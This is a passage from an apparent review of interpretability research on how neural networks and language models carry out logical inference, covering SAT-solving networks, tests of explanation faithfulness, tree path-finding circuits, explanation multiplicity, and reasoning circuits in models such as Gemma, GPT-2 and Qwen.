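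This is good evidence for the first premise in one respect, since the whole procedure fits in three short steps. But although the task is pure logic, none of the steps derives one fact from another, so a researcher looking for a chain of deductions in this network would not find one. The method also works only because the problem is tiny. Ten variables have 1,024 assignments, twice as many as the layer has neurons, and twenty have over a million.

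### One formula, two descriptions of the neurons

The 34 neurons do not match the 32 assignments one to one, so Palumbo and colleagues described them in two ways. In the simpler descriptions, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The others are small decision trees, which can also include exceptions, such as "active if TTFFF satisfies the formula, unless FTFTF does too".

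Consider this formula, where every pair of brackets is one clause:

(a or b) (not a or b) (not c or d) (not c or not d) (not e or a) (not e or not a) (a or d) (not a or not d) (b or d) (b or not e)

The first two clauses force b to be true. The next two force c to be false, and the two after that do the same for e. Clauses seven and eight require exactly one of a and d to be true, and the last two add nothing, because b is already true. So only two assignments satisfy the formula, TTFFF and FTFTF. The table applies the published descriptions of four neurons to this formula.

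| Neuron | "Or" description | Active? | Decision tree | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | TFFFF or TFTFF or TTFFF | yes | TFFFF | no |
| 36 | TTFFF | yes | TTFFF, unless FTFTF | no |
| 150 | FTFTF | yes | FTFTF, unless TTFFF | no |
| 41 | FFFFF or FTFFF | no | FFFFF | no |

Both sets of descriptions predict that the other 30 neurons are inactive. The "or" descriptions predict three active neurons, which gives the correct answer, SAT. The decision trees describe the neurons better overall, but they give the wrong answer here, UNSAT. The trees for neurons 36 and 150 each list the other neuron's assignment as an exception, and the trees predict no active neurons.

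### Four tests of an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues found this conflict because they tested the explanation inside the network as well as at its output. They propose four requirements, which they call axioms. They divide the network into n components and the explanation into n matching steps, h₁ to hₙ. Tᵢ(x) denotes the network's activations after i components on input x, and Hᵢ(x) denotes the symbols that the first i steps of the explanation produce. A function αᵢ translates activations into symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. Rᵢ is the part of the network after component i.

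| Axiom | What has to match | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The states of the network and the explanation after i steps | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) |
| Component equivalence | The same, but step i of the explanation starts from the network's own previous state | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answers before and after the explanation replaces its first i components | Tₙ(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) |
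| Component replaceability | The network's answers before and after the explanation replaces component i alone | Tₙ(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, so a smaller ε means a better explanation. Researchers can estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs.

The prefix versions matter because small errors can accumulate. If every step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, up to 10% of inputs could be wrong after ten steps, and all of them could be wrong after a hundred. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in their explanation's parsing step with random ones. The component scores for the two later steps did not change, because each of those tests starts from the network's correct state, but the prefix error at the output rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

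### What the tests found

The table gives the error rates for the first two steps of the explanation. When the last step, which combines the neurons, was tested alone, its output differed from the network's on only 0.4% of inputs.

| Step of the explanation | Internal state wrong | Answer changes if the explanation replaces the network up to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the clauses | under 0.01% | 4.2% |
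| 34 neurons, "or" descriptions | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The 31% error rate counts a formula as a failure if the description is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons, so the error per neuron is much lower. If errors were independent across neurons, the "or" descriptions would be wrong about each neuron about 1.1% of the time, and the trees about 0.6%. However, both accounts predict that every neuron is inactive when a formula is unsatisfiable, and that half of the data is probably easier to predict. Failure rates on satisfiable formulas may be nearly twice as high as those in the table.

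The 0.3% in the last column can't show that the network checks all the cases, because any correct 2-SAT solver would agree with the network's answers just as often. The "or" descriptions together are such a solver. They list all 32 assignments, so at least one is true exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and they disagree with the network only when it makes a mistake, which happens on about 0.24% of formulas. The efficient deductive method would agree with the network equally often, although the network doesn't use it. The evidence that the network checks all the cases comes from its internal states, where the "or" descriptions do badly.

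The trees fit the neurons better but make a worse solver. The exceptions in the example cancel out, but two of the 32 assignments, TFTFF and TTTFT, appear in the trees only as exceptions, so the trees give the wrong answer if one of these is the only assignment that works. Which description is more faithful depends on whether the network's states or its answers matter more.

The test also depends on what counts as "active". Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5 when they translated activations into symbols, but gave every active neuron an activation of 2 when they translated back. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changed the answer on 13.5% of inputs with the "or" descriptions and on 24.9% with the trees.

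The output weights explain why. Before the neurons contribute, the score for SAT can be almost 6 points below the level at which the network would answer SAT. Each neuron adds a little over 2.9 points per unit of activation, so a neuron at 2 can usually close the gap alone. A neuron at 0.5 adds only about 1.5 points, so several moderately active neurons may have to combine. The rule "SAT if any neuron is active" therefore simplifies the network's actual computation, which is a weighted sum with a threshold.

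The parsing score is near-perfect only if "a or b" and "b or a" count as the same clause. If the order has to match, the error is about 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because order doesn't affect the logic and has very little effect on the second layer.

### The same tests on modular addition

The choice is harder to defend when the explanation contains continuous numbers. Palumbo and colleagues also tested the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which a network adds two numbers by rotating points around circles. Nanda and colleagues' original evidence resembled the two component axioms but not the prefix axioms.

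Real numbers can't be expected to match exactly, so the researchers had to decide which differences to ignore. For the first step, they rounded the sines and cosines to three decimal places. For the second, which computes the sine and cosine of the sum, they treated two states as equal if the later steps would do the same thing with both. The explanation then matched on every test input. When they instead rounded the second step to one decimal place, it failed on every input.

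Palumbo and colleagues conclude that the explanation passes, but they acknowledge that their definition of equality weakens the internal test. If two states count as equal whenever they have the same later effects, testing the state is not very different from testing the output. The failure at one decimal place also concerns the step where the Clock and Pizza accounts differ. It doesn't settle the dispute, because either the Pizza's extra factor or an imprecise Clock would probably cause a failure like this.

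### Other networks, other procedures

Not all networks trained on logical formulas check every case. In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to produce an assignment that satisfies a given formula with at most five variables. Its encoder reads the formula and its decoder writes the answer. It succeeded on 93% of unseen formulas. Passing the encoder's intermediate layers to the decoder showed what the network would have answered at each stage.

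One formula required exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to be true. After layer three, the network's answer made both a and d false, apparently because both appear with a "not". This is wrong because it makes both statements true. After layer four, the answer correctly made a false and d true. In general, the middle layers seemed to treat the parts of a formula separately before later layers accounted for how the parts interact. The last two layers also removed variables that the answer didn't need.

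*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) studies graph neural networks that pass messages between a formula's variables and clauses. It explains them as a continuous relaxation, in which variables can take values between true and false during the search for a solution. Networks evidently have a lot of freedom in how they reach the right answers, even when an exact logical rule determines what those answers are.

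### Climbing a tree backwards

The clearest case of step-by-step inference in a small network comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024). The network receives a list of the connections in a 16-node tree, a goal at the end of one branch, and the root, and must write out the path from the root to the goal. Each connection works like a rule ("from 4 you can get to 9"), and the path is like a proof that the goal is reachable.

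The network had six layers with one attention head each and was trained on 150,000 trees. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. It has to choose the right branch at the root before it has written anything, so it can't write out intermediate steps to find the path first.

Suppose a tree includes the connections 4→9, 4→2, 9→7, 9→1, 7→12 and 7→5. The root is 4 and the goal is 12. The network works backwards from the goal:

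| Layer | What the attention head does at the last position | Node reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | 12 |
| 2 | Finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies its start | 7 |
| 3 | Finds the connection that ends in 7 and copies its start | 9 |
| 4 | Finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies its start | 4 |

If a path traced backwards has reached 4, and a connection runs from 9 to 4, the next node must be 9. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that make this step "deduction heads". These heads can match the end of a connection and copy its start because the first layer has already copied each start to the position of its end. In support of this, a probe at the position where a connection ends could barely identify the connection before the first layer, but identified it perfectly afterwards.

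Computer scientists call this method backward chaining, and many older rule-based programs used it. It closely matches the prediction from the second premise, with one head in each layer carrying out one step of inference.

### Where causal scrubbing confirms the account

The researchers tested the account with causal scrubbing. If an explanation is right about what an activation represents, replacing it with an activation that represents the same thing on another input should not change the model's answer. On this account, the head in layer 3 writes the node two steps above the goal, so the researchers replaced its output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that position. Unlike ordinary activation patching, causal scrubbing keeps the property of interest the same and checks that the answer does not change.

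The score compares the network's average error, or loss L, after the replacement with its normal loss and with the loss from giving every node the same probability:

score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

A score of 1 means the replacement did not hurt performance, and 0 means the network did no better than chance. For paths of up to five steps, the score was close to 1 for every head. Backward chaining can cover at most five steps in one pass, because the first of the six layers only prepares the connections.

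However, causal scrubbing can give a wrong explanation a perfect score. Palumbo and colleagues discuss an example in which a network computes 1/x where the explanation has x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so swapping their activations at that point doesn't change the output, and scrubbing misses the error. Their own axioms can catch it, but only if the translations between activations and symbols have to be simple, for instance linear. Otherwise the translation itself can convert between 1/x and x. For the tree network, scrubbing is therefore strong evidence about which node each head passes on, but weaker evidence about how the head represents that node.

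### Where the account breaks down

On paths longer than five steps, the account still fits the first four layers but fails for the heads in the last two, where the same replacements made the network choose wrong nodes with high confidence. The network also does two other things on these paths.

The network can run backward chaining from several places at once. It uses input positions that carry no information needed for the task, such as the commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If one register holds the path A→E→B and the last position holds B→C→G, the network can join them at B and move several steps up the tree at once. After layer four, a probe could read these partial paths from the registers with a score of 93 out of 100. Replacing the registers' activations with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps and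 hardly any at five, but a large effect on longer paths.

The other is a guess made by the last two heads, which lower the score of the node at the end of each connection and raise the score of the node at its start. A node at the tip of a branch ends a connection but never starts one, so its score falls. For most other nodes, the two effects roughly cancel. But the heads ignore connections that start at the current node, so they don't lower the scores of its children, and the children that have children of their own end up with the highest scores. In the example, with the path at 4, this would favour 9 over 2 if 2 is a dead end. The guess is often right on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches.

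A head in layer 5 or 6 can therefore be a deduction head on one tree and part of a guessing rule on another. This complicates the second premise, because identifying the head is not enough to know which step it performs. The 99.7% accuracy doesn't reveal the difference either, since a user who saw only correct paths would have no reason to suspect that the network had guessed some of the turns.

Two features of the experiment also made the circuit easier to find. Each node had one token for starting a connection and another for ending one. The analysis covered only inputs that listed the connections from the tips of the branches up to the root, though the network had trained on shuffled lists. The researchers' first look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms that used different registers.

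### How many explanations fit one network

Like the two solvers that agreed with the 2-SAT network's answers, quite different explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues measured how common this is in networks that computed simple logical functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

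Researchers use two strategies in practice. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. For one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, giving roughly 45,000 explanations. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. This gave 159 perfect matches. These numbers grew with the size of the network.

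Even an XOR network with two hidden neurons can be interpreted in several ways. One such network has hidden neurons h = ReLU(a + b) and g = ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is h − 2g.

| a | b | h | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The obvious reading is that h computes "a or b", g computes "a and b", and the output is "h and not g". Because g is never active without h, "exactly one of h and g" describes the output equally well. We could also let a silent neuron stand for "true", so that h computes "neither a nor b". With two choices for each neuron and two for the output, this circuit has eight interpretations. Some differ only in wording, but "h and not g" and "exactly one of h and g" predict different outputs if a researcher forces g on while h is off.

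That suggests more interventions could help with the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a case in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is. Either component alone explains the behaviour, and the two explanations are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help. But forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which contradicts the explanation that includes only B. Testing both components this way leaves only the explanation that includes both. If researchers can't run these tests, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices rather than picking one.

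Another reply is that some of the variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations can't be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of detail. A circuit trivially explains itself, and any useful explanation leaves something out. This argument covers explanations that are compatible, such as "it adds the numbers" and an account of how it adds them, but not a pair like the deductive 2-SAT solver and the one that checks every case, which describe different steps.

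Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic answer, that an explanation only has to predict what the network will do or help people control it. That may be enough for many purposes, but not for showing that inference circuits are easier to interpret, because a short, readable account of a circuit is weak evidence if thousands of other accounts fit equally well.

### Whether the problem reaches language models

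Tiny networks could be a special case, because a handful of neurons and four possible inputs provide few ways to test an explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the problem is worse in larger models. A model's answer depends on a sum of many small contributions, and the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the model's size that some circuits with little in common must give almost the same sum. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change the prediction. The proof relies on certain assumptions, including that the model behaves roughly linearly for small changes, and it doesn't show that researchers will come across such circuits.

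Experiments suggest that the circuit researchers find depends heavily on their method. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. Varying seven choices in the method, using only options other researchers had published, gave 7,561 results. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Summaries of the circuits most often placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers (41%), followed by the late layers (28%). The circuits still carried some information, since summaries disagreed for 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, compared with 42% for random circuits.

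In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required chaining two facts, such as that Simba is the hero of *The Lion King* and that Scar is Simba's enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer (Simba in this example). In 28 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one.

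Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, explanations may be closer to unique where a model is confident.

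A circuit can also be stable without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits for different tasks shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks, so finding the part of a model that does logic would probably require searching among individual neurons, which are far more numerous than heads and layers.

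## Logical reasoning inside large language models

Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share most of their heads and layers. This is to be expected in a language model, because training doesn't reserve any part of it for logic. The heads that apply a rule may also help translate a sentence or recall a country's capital. Premise 2, that identifiable components carry out the steps of a deduction, is therefore a stronger claim about a language model than about a small network trained only on trees or formulas.

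The best evidence comes from *A Implies B*, which mainly studies Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. The model is given the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", told that A and D are true and B is false, and asked about C.

### Four families of heads

The researchers put worked examples into the prompt so that the model would answer with a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." They studied only how it chose the first word, "A". To choose that word correctly, the model must find the right rule and fact before writing anything. About 83% of its proofs were correct, and the incorrect ones all went wrong at the first word.

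To find the heads involved, the researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word from "A" to "D". They then patched activations from the altered prompt into the original run and looked for heads that moved the answer towards "D". Thirteen heads from four families stood out. The attention figures in the table exclude the worked examples.

| Family | Heads | Layers | What a typical head does | Lead of "A" over "D" without the family |
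|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19–23 | From the "C" in the question, puts over 85% of its attention on the "C" that ends the first rule | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20–24 | From the end of the prompt, puts about half of its attention on the "C" in the question, where the first family has stored the rule | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 4 | 24–26 | From the end of the prompt, puts about 60% of its attention on "A is true" | 0.17 |
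| Decision | 2 | 28–30 | From the end of the prompt, puts about 80% of its attention on the word "A" | −1.11 |

The last column comes from a test of whether these heads are enough. The researchers let the 13 heads run normally and froze all the others at their activations from the altered prompt. The lead of "A" over "D" was then 94% of its normal size. When they froze the 13 as well, the lead was −1 times its normal size, meaning the model preferred "D" as strongly as it had preferred "A" before. The column shows the result of freezing one family along with the other heads.

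The researchers conclude that every family of heads is critical, but the model still slightly preferred the right answer without the fact-processing heads. This can happen because a model that has found the rule "A or B implies C" can already dismiss D, which isn't in the rule, and needs the facts only to choose between A and B. When the researchers swapped the truth values in the facts, the fact-processing heads had the strongest effect on the answer. Swapping the order of the two rules similarly identified the rule-locating heads.

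Separate heads handle separate steps in a sensible order, which is close to what premise 2 predicts. But the 94% figure overstates how much of the reasoning the 13 heads explain, because the MLP layers ran freely throughout the test. The two prompts are also identical up to the question, so anything the model had worked out by then was the same in both runs. The researchers call the model's reasoning lazy because the core circuit becomes active only after the question, but this comparison alone can't rule out that the model does some of the reasoning earlier.

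Mistral-7B and the larger Gemma-2-27B have similar families of heads, but Gemma-2-27B's circuit is more parallel. Some of its fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads and affect the answer directly. It also has heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the rule and strongly affect the answer when that word changes. Model size may not explain these extra heads, because the 27B model's task included both "and" and "or", while the 9B model's task included only "or". If the word is always "or", a model can look for whichever of A and B is true without needing to represent what "or" means.

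### A small network that mixes its steps

The researchers had expected to find something less tidy in the language models, because of what they had seen in small transformers trained only on this kind of problem. One of these, with three layers of three attention heads each and no MLP layers, learned a longer version of the task and got every word of every test answer right.

In one example, the rules are "K implies D", "V implies E", "D or E implies A", "P implies T" and "T implies S". K and P are true and V is false. The proof has to start from P if the question is about S and from K if it is about A, and the network handles the two questions differently.

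1. At the position of the question, the second layer writes a vector that is positive along a certain direction for questions about the simple chain (P, T, S) and negative for questions about the chain with "or". This sign determines how the third layer behaves.
2. If the question is about S, the second layer has already found P, and a linear probe can read the answer there with more than 97% accuracy. The third layer only copies it.
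3. If the question is about A, the first two layers produce a partial answer. When the rule contains "or", they pass on variables that are true, here K or P. When it contains "and", they pass on variables that are false.
4. The third layer identifies the two variables that start this chain, K and V, and combines them with the partial answer. Only K fits both.

The researchers estimated the vector in step 1 by averaging over many questions about the simple chain. When they subtracted it on 500 such questions, the network consistently gave the first word for the other chain instead. Adding it to questions about the other chain made the third layer attend to the question, as it would for the simple chain, but the network's answer was wrong more than 90% of the time. This makes sense, because the network doesn't seem to work out the simple chain's answer unless the question is about that chain.

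The specialist network is more accurate than Gemma-2-9B but less modular, because it has no separate families of heads for reading facts and deciding what to write. This counts somewhat against the expectation that inference is most clearly laid out in a network that does nothing else. However, nine heads leave little room for specialisation, and the two models also differ in size, training and the length of the problems, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. The researchers could also explain most of what the small network does, even though its steps share components.

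### What the heads carry

Most of the evidence in *A Implies B* concerns attention patterns, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it copies. When a rule-locating head attends to the "C" at the end of a rule, it might copy the names of the variables A and B, the position of the rule in the prompt, or something no one has considered.

Names such as "decision head" can also suggest more than the experiments support. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such roles in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The tasks involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, not logic. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head seemed a promising candidate for selecting the operation in problems about clock times. Removing it and four others damaged the answers, and restoring that head's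 normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Probes could also read task information from the selected heads.

If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. This patch raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control patch from a prompt that called for the same operation raised it by 1.34. The head therefore seemed to carry broad information about the prompt rather than the operation. No head that Quirke tested this way passed. However, the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and other components might still carry such instructions.

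### Eleven rules in four models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 types of rule, which is a broader basis for claims about logic than one puzzle with one kind of rule. The rules include De Morgan's laws, by which "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is", and the model has to continue with "True" or "False". Harder prompts require an intermediate conclusion first. The four models tested were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

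The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average, layer by layer. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle ones, and the final query ("C is") in the late ones. This order held in all four models, and also when the expression came before the facts.

Part of this order follows from how transformers work. The model produces its answer at the last position, and only attention heads can move information there, so changing the activations for the facts near the last layer can hardly affect the answer. The query comes at the end of the prompt, so it was likely to dominate the late layers whatever the model was doing. The order of the other two parts is more informative. Reversing the prompt did not reverse their order across the layers, as it should have if the model simply processed them in the order they appeared.

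The analysis covers only successful reasoning. Chen and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which changing one fact reverses the answer, and kept a pair only if the model got both right. When the facts came first, the two Qwen models passed on 75% and 77% of pairs, Llama on 38% and Mistral on 35%. Random guessing would pass on 25%, so Llama and Mistral may have passed some pairs by luck. The models could be doing something quite different when they fail, and someone trying to explain a model's mistake would care most about those cases.

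Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather information at the end of each part of the prompt, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False". In the Qwen models, removing heads with these roles did much more damage than removing other heads. In Llama, removing only eight heads of one role did nearly all the damage, and the roles did not separate cleanly. In Mistral, removing heads with no assigned role was also harmful. The stages therefore generalise across models better than the heads that carry them out, which supports premise 2 more for layers than for individual components.

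On harder problems, the positions that hold the truth values kept affecting the answer in the late layers, after most of the information had moved to the query. The correlation between a rule's difficulty and this late effect averaged about 0.45. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model uses the facts again when it can't compress everything it needs into a single forward path.

The heads that Chen and colleagues identified find and move the information, but none of the three roles includes working out that "not A or not B" is true when B is false. The MLP layers may do this, but the researchers could show only when those layers matter, not what they compute.

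### Choosing the next step in a written proof

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to complete all of it before producing the first word. Nguyen and colleagues studied five models that wrote deductions in a fixed symbolic format. At each step the model lists the known facts it will use, ends the list, names a rule and writes down what follows. The problems contained between 8 and 18 facts and rules in total.

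The researchers first looked for the words about which the models were least confident. Three decisions accounted for most of the uncertainty:

- which fact to use,
- whether to add another fact or stop,
- which rule to apply.

For each decision, researchers made pairs of prompts that called for different choices and patched the attention heads at the position just before the choice. About 3% of the heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) restored nearly all of the normal preference when the model chose a fact or a rule. For the decision to stop, they restored roughly 60–85%. One head in Llama accounted for about 30% of the effect on choosing a rule.

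The heads that read the facts and rules were harder to isolate. They sat in earlier layers, and for most kinds of information the leading ones restored much less of the normal behaviour. Removing them often did little harm, probably because other heads had read the same information. Many heads also served more than one purpose. For instance, one in layer 17 of Llama helped choose both facts and rules. These results fit premise 2 for the heads that make decisions, but much less well for the heads that read the information those decisions depend on.

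Removing the leading heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of the models' reasoning steps to almost zero. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still produced text in the right format, but the steps no longer followed from one another. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also fell, though by much less. The researchers removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the task, so some of the damage may not reflect what the heads normally do.

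Once the model had written down the facts and the rule, it usually predicted the conclusion with high confidence, so writing the conclusion was not one of the three difficult decisions. The circuits in this study therefore explain how a model searches for its next step more than how it draws the inference. These results are useful because a proof with many available rules mostly requires search. Deduction in the narrow sense, getting from "F and K imply E" to E, was easy for the model, and the experiments did not cover its circuit.

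### A syllogism completed by suppression

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) is the study that comes closest to explaining the inference itself. It examines syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion connect three categories. Kim, Valentino and Freitas gave GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C. The main competing answer is B, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion.

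A person would reason that everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C. The model does something else.

1. Some heads treat the conclusion as a repetition of the first premise. "A are" came earlier, followed by B, so they copy B forward as the likely next word.
2. Heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that the B in the second premise repeats the B in the first.
3. A head in layer 11 reads the repeated B and writes a signal at the position of C that lowers the score of B.
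4. Later heads carry this signal and information about C to the end of the prompt, and the prediction changes from B to C.

Kim and colleagues identified nine heads that carry information about the terms to the end, five of which push towards the wrong answer. The researchers describe the circuit as a form of error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert applies rules of inference. The circuit has few steps and identifiable components, so it satisfies the first two premises quite well. But someone who expected to find deduction would have been looking for the wrong procedure, as with the 2-SAT network that tried every case.

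The circuit passed tests with letters and with numbers. Replacing its heads' outputs with averages made the model perform worse, and keeping only its heads restored full performance. The circuit also still worked when the wording changed from "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

Results for other kinds of syllogism were mixed. Kim and colleagues tested all 15 forms that are valid whatever the categories contain. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the five forms without a negative premise. It was never sufficient for the ten forms that contain "no" or "not", and on those the model chose the right term only 4–59% of the time. This suggests that the circuit does not embody a general principle of inference, which one would expect to apply to "no" as well as "all".

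The tests covered only valid argument forms, so the results also don't show what the circuit does with an invalid one. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", the repeated term is again B, but "all A are C" does not follow. A mechanism that suppresses any repeated term might complete this argument with C as readily as it completes a valid one.

### When the terms have familiar meanings

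Letters show the circuit most clearly because they have no learned associations. Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. Some arguments had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are". Others had false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". The conclusion follows logically in both cases.

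Removing the circuit harmed the model's performance with both true and false premises, so the model still used the circuit. The circuit alone recovered most of the normal performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, which suggests that heads outside the circuit had become important.

A second experiment tested the influence of meaning more directly. In "All X are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all X are", the answer is "mortal" whatever X is, so replacing X should not change the model's preference for "mortal" over "humans". Replacing X made almost no difference on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words, it reduced the right answer's lead by an average of 0.66, about three times the original lead. The effect varied widely between arguments, but something the model had learned about men or pilots was clearly affecting a step where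 it should have been irrelevant.

Newer models are also less accurate with words than with letters, especially when the premises are false. Llama 3.2 1B, which shows a similar pattern of suppression, chose the right term every time with letters, but with words it did so 81% of the time when the premises were true and 70% when they were false. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 100%, 99% and 90%, and its suppression occurs at the last position instead of the position of C. In larger GPT-2 models, individual heads contributed in more complex ways. The largest GPT-2 model did worse than smaller ones with letters but better with words, and Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge influences it more.

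This is a problem for the original comparison between inference circuits and learned knowledge. The abstract circuit is fairly easy to interpret, but explaining why a model got the argument about pilots wrong would also require interpreting the heads that encode knowledge about pilots. Almost every argument in ordinary use similarly involves knowledge of its subject.

### Whether validity and plausibility share a direction

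An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People often confuse validity with the truth of the conclusion, and accept invalid arguments because they agree with the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found this effect in ten language models and looked for its cause in the models' activations.

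The experiment used 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories. One, "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats", is valid but has a false conclusion. Another, "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines", is invalid but has a true conclusion. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy when it judged validity without writing out any reasoning.

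| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 98.0% |

The content effect is the average advantage when logic and plausibility point the same way:

CE = ½ [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 percentage points

The researchers report this as a score of 0.348, where 0 would mean that plausibility made no difference and 1 that it decided every answer.

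To find a vector for validity, they averaged the activations at the last position before the answer over the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They found a vector for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether conclusions were true or false. Adding or subtracting either vector in the late layers reversed nearly all the model's answers to the corresponding question.

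The validity and plausibility directions overlapped substantially, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models studied most closely. The validity direction overlapped much less with two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether one category includes another. Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged validity often changed its verdict, and adding the validity vector changed judgements of plausibility.

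Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar directions also tended to show a larger content effect. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether logic and learned meaning can be separated inside a language model, and it suggests that they are partly entangled. An overlap of 0.48 to 0.64 means that only about 23–41% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other, so the model does represent the difference between a valid argument and a true conclusion, even if it doesn't fully separate them.

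The overlap could also arise because the vectors partly represent the word the model is about to output, since "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. The researchers took the activations just before the model answered and sorted them by the answer it was about to give. Steering worked only in the late layers, which also fits this explanation. The controls make it less likely that any pair of two-way judgements would overlap this much, but they don't rule out this explanation because neither involves approving or rejecting a statement.

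When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step before answering, its content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 0.348 to 0.096. But across the models, the overlap between the directions did not differ significantly with and without this reasoning. Shared directions alone therefore can't produce the bias. Perhaps a model that has written down a correct derivation only needs to read off the answer, so the entanglement is less likely to bias it. The researchers leave the explanation open.

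They also don't know why the overlap arises. They guess that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model is rarely trained on valid arguments for absurd conclusions and has little need to learn the difference.

### Trying to pull them apart

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether they could remove any influence of meaning on a model's judgements of validity. They averaged the model's activations over all the questions about validity and subtracted the average over all the questions about plausibility. Adding 1.5 times the resulting vector at a well-chosen layer reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

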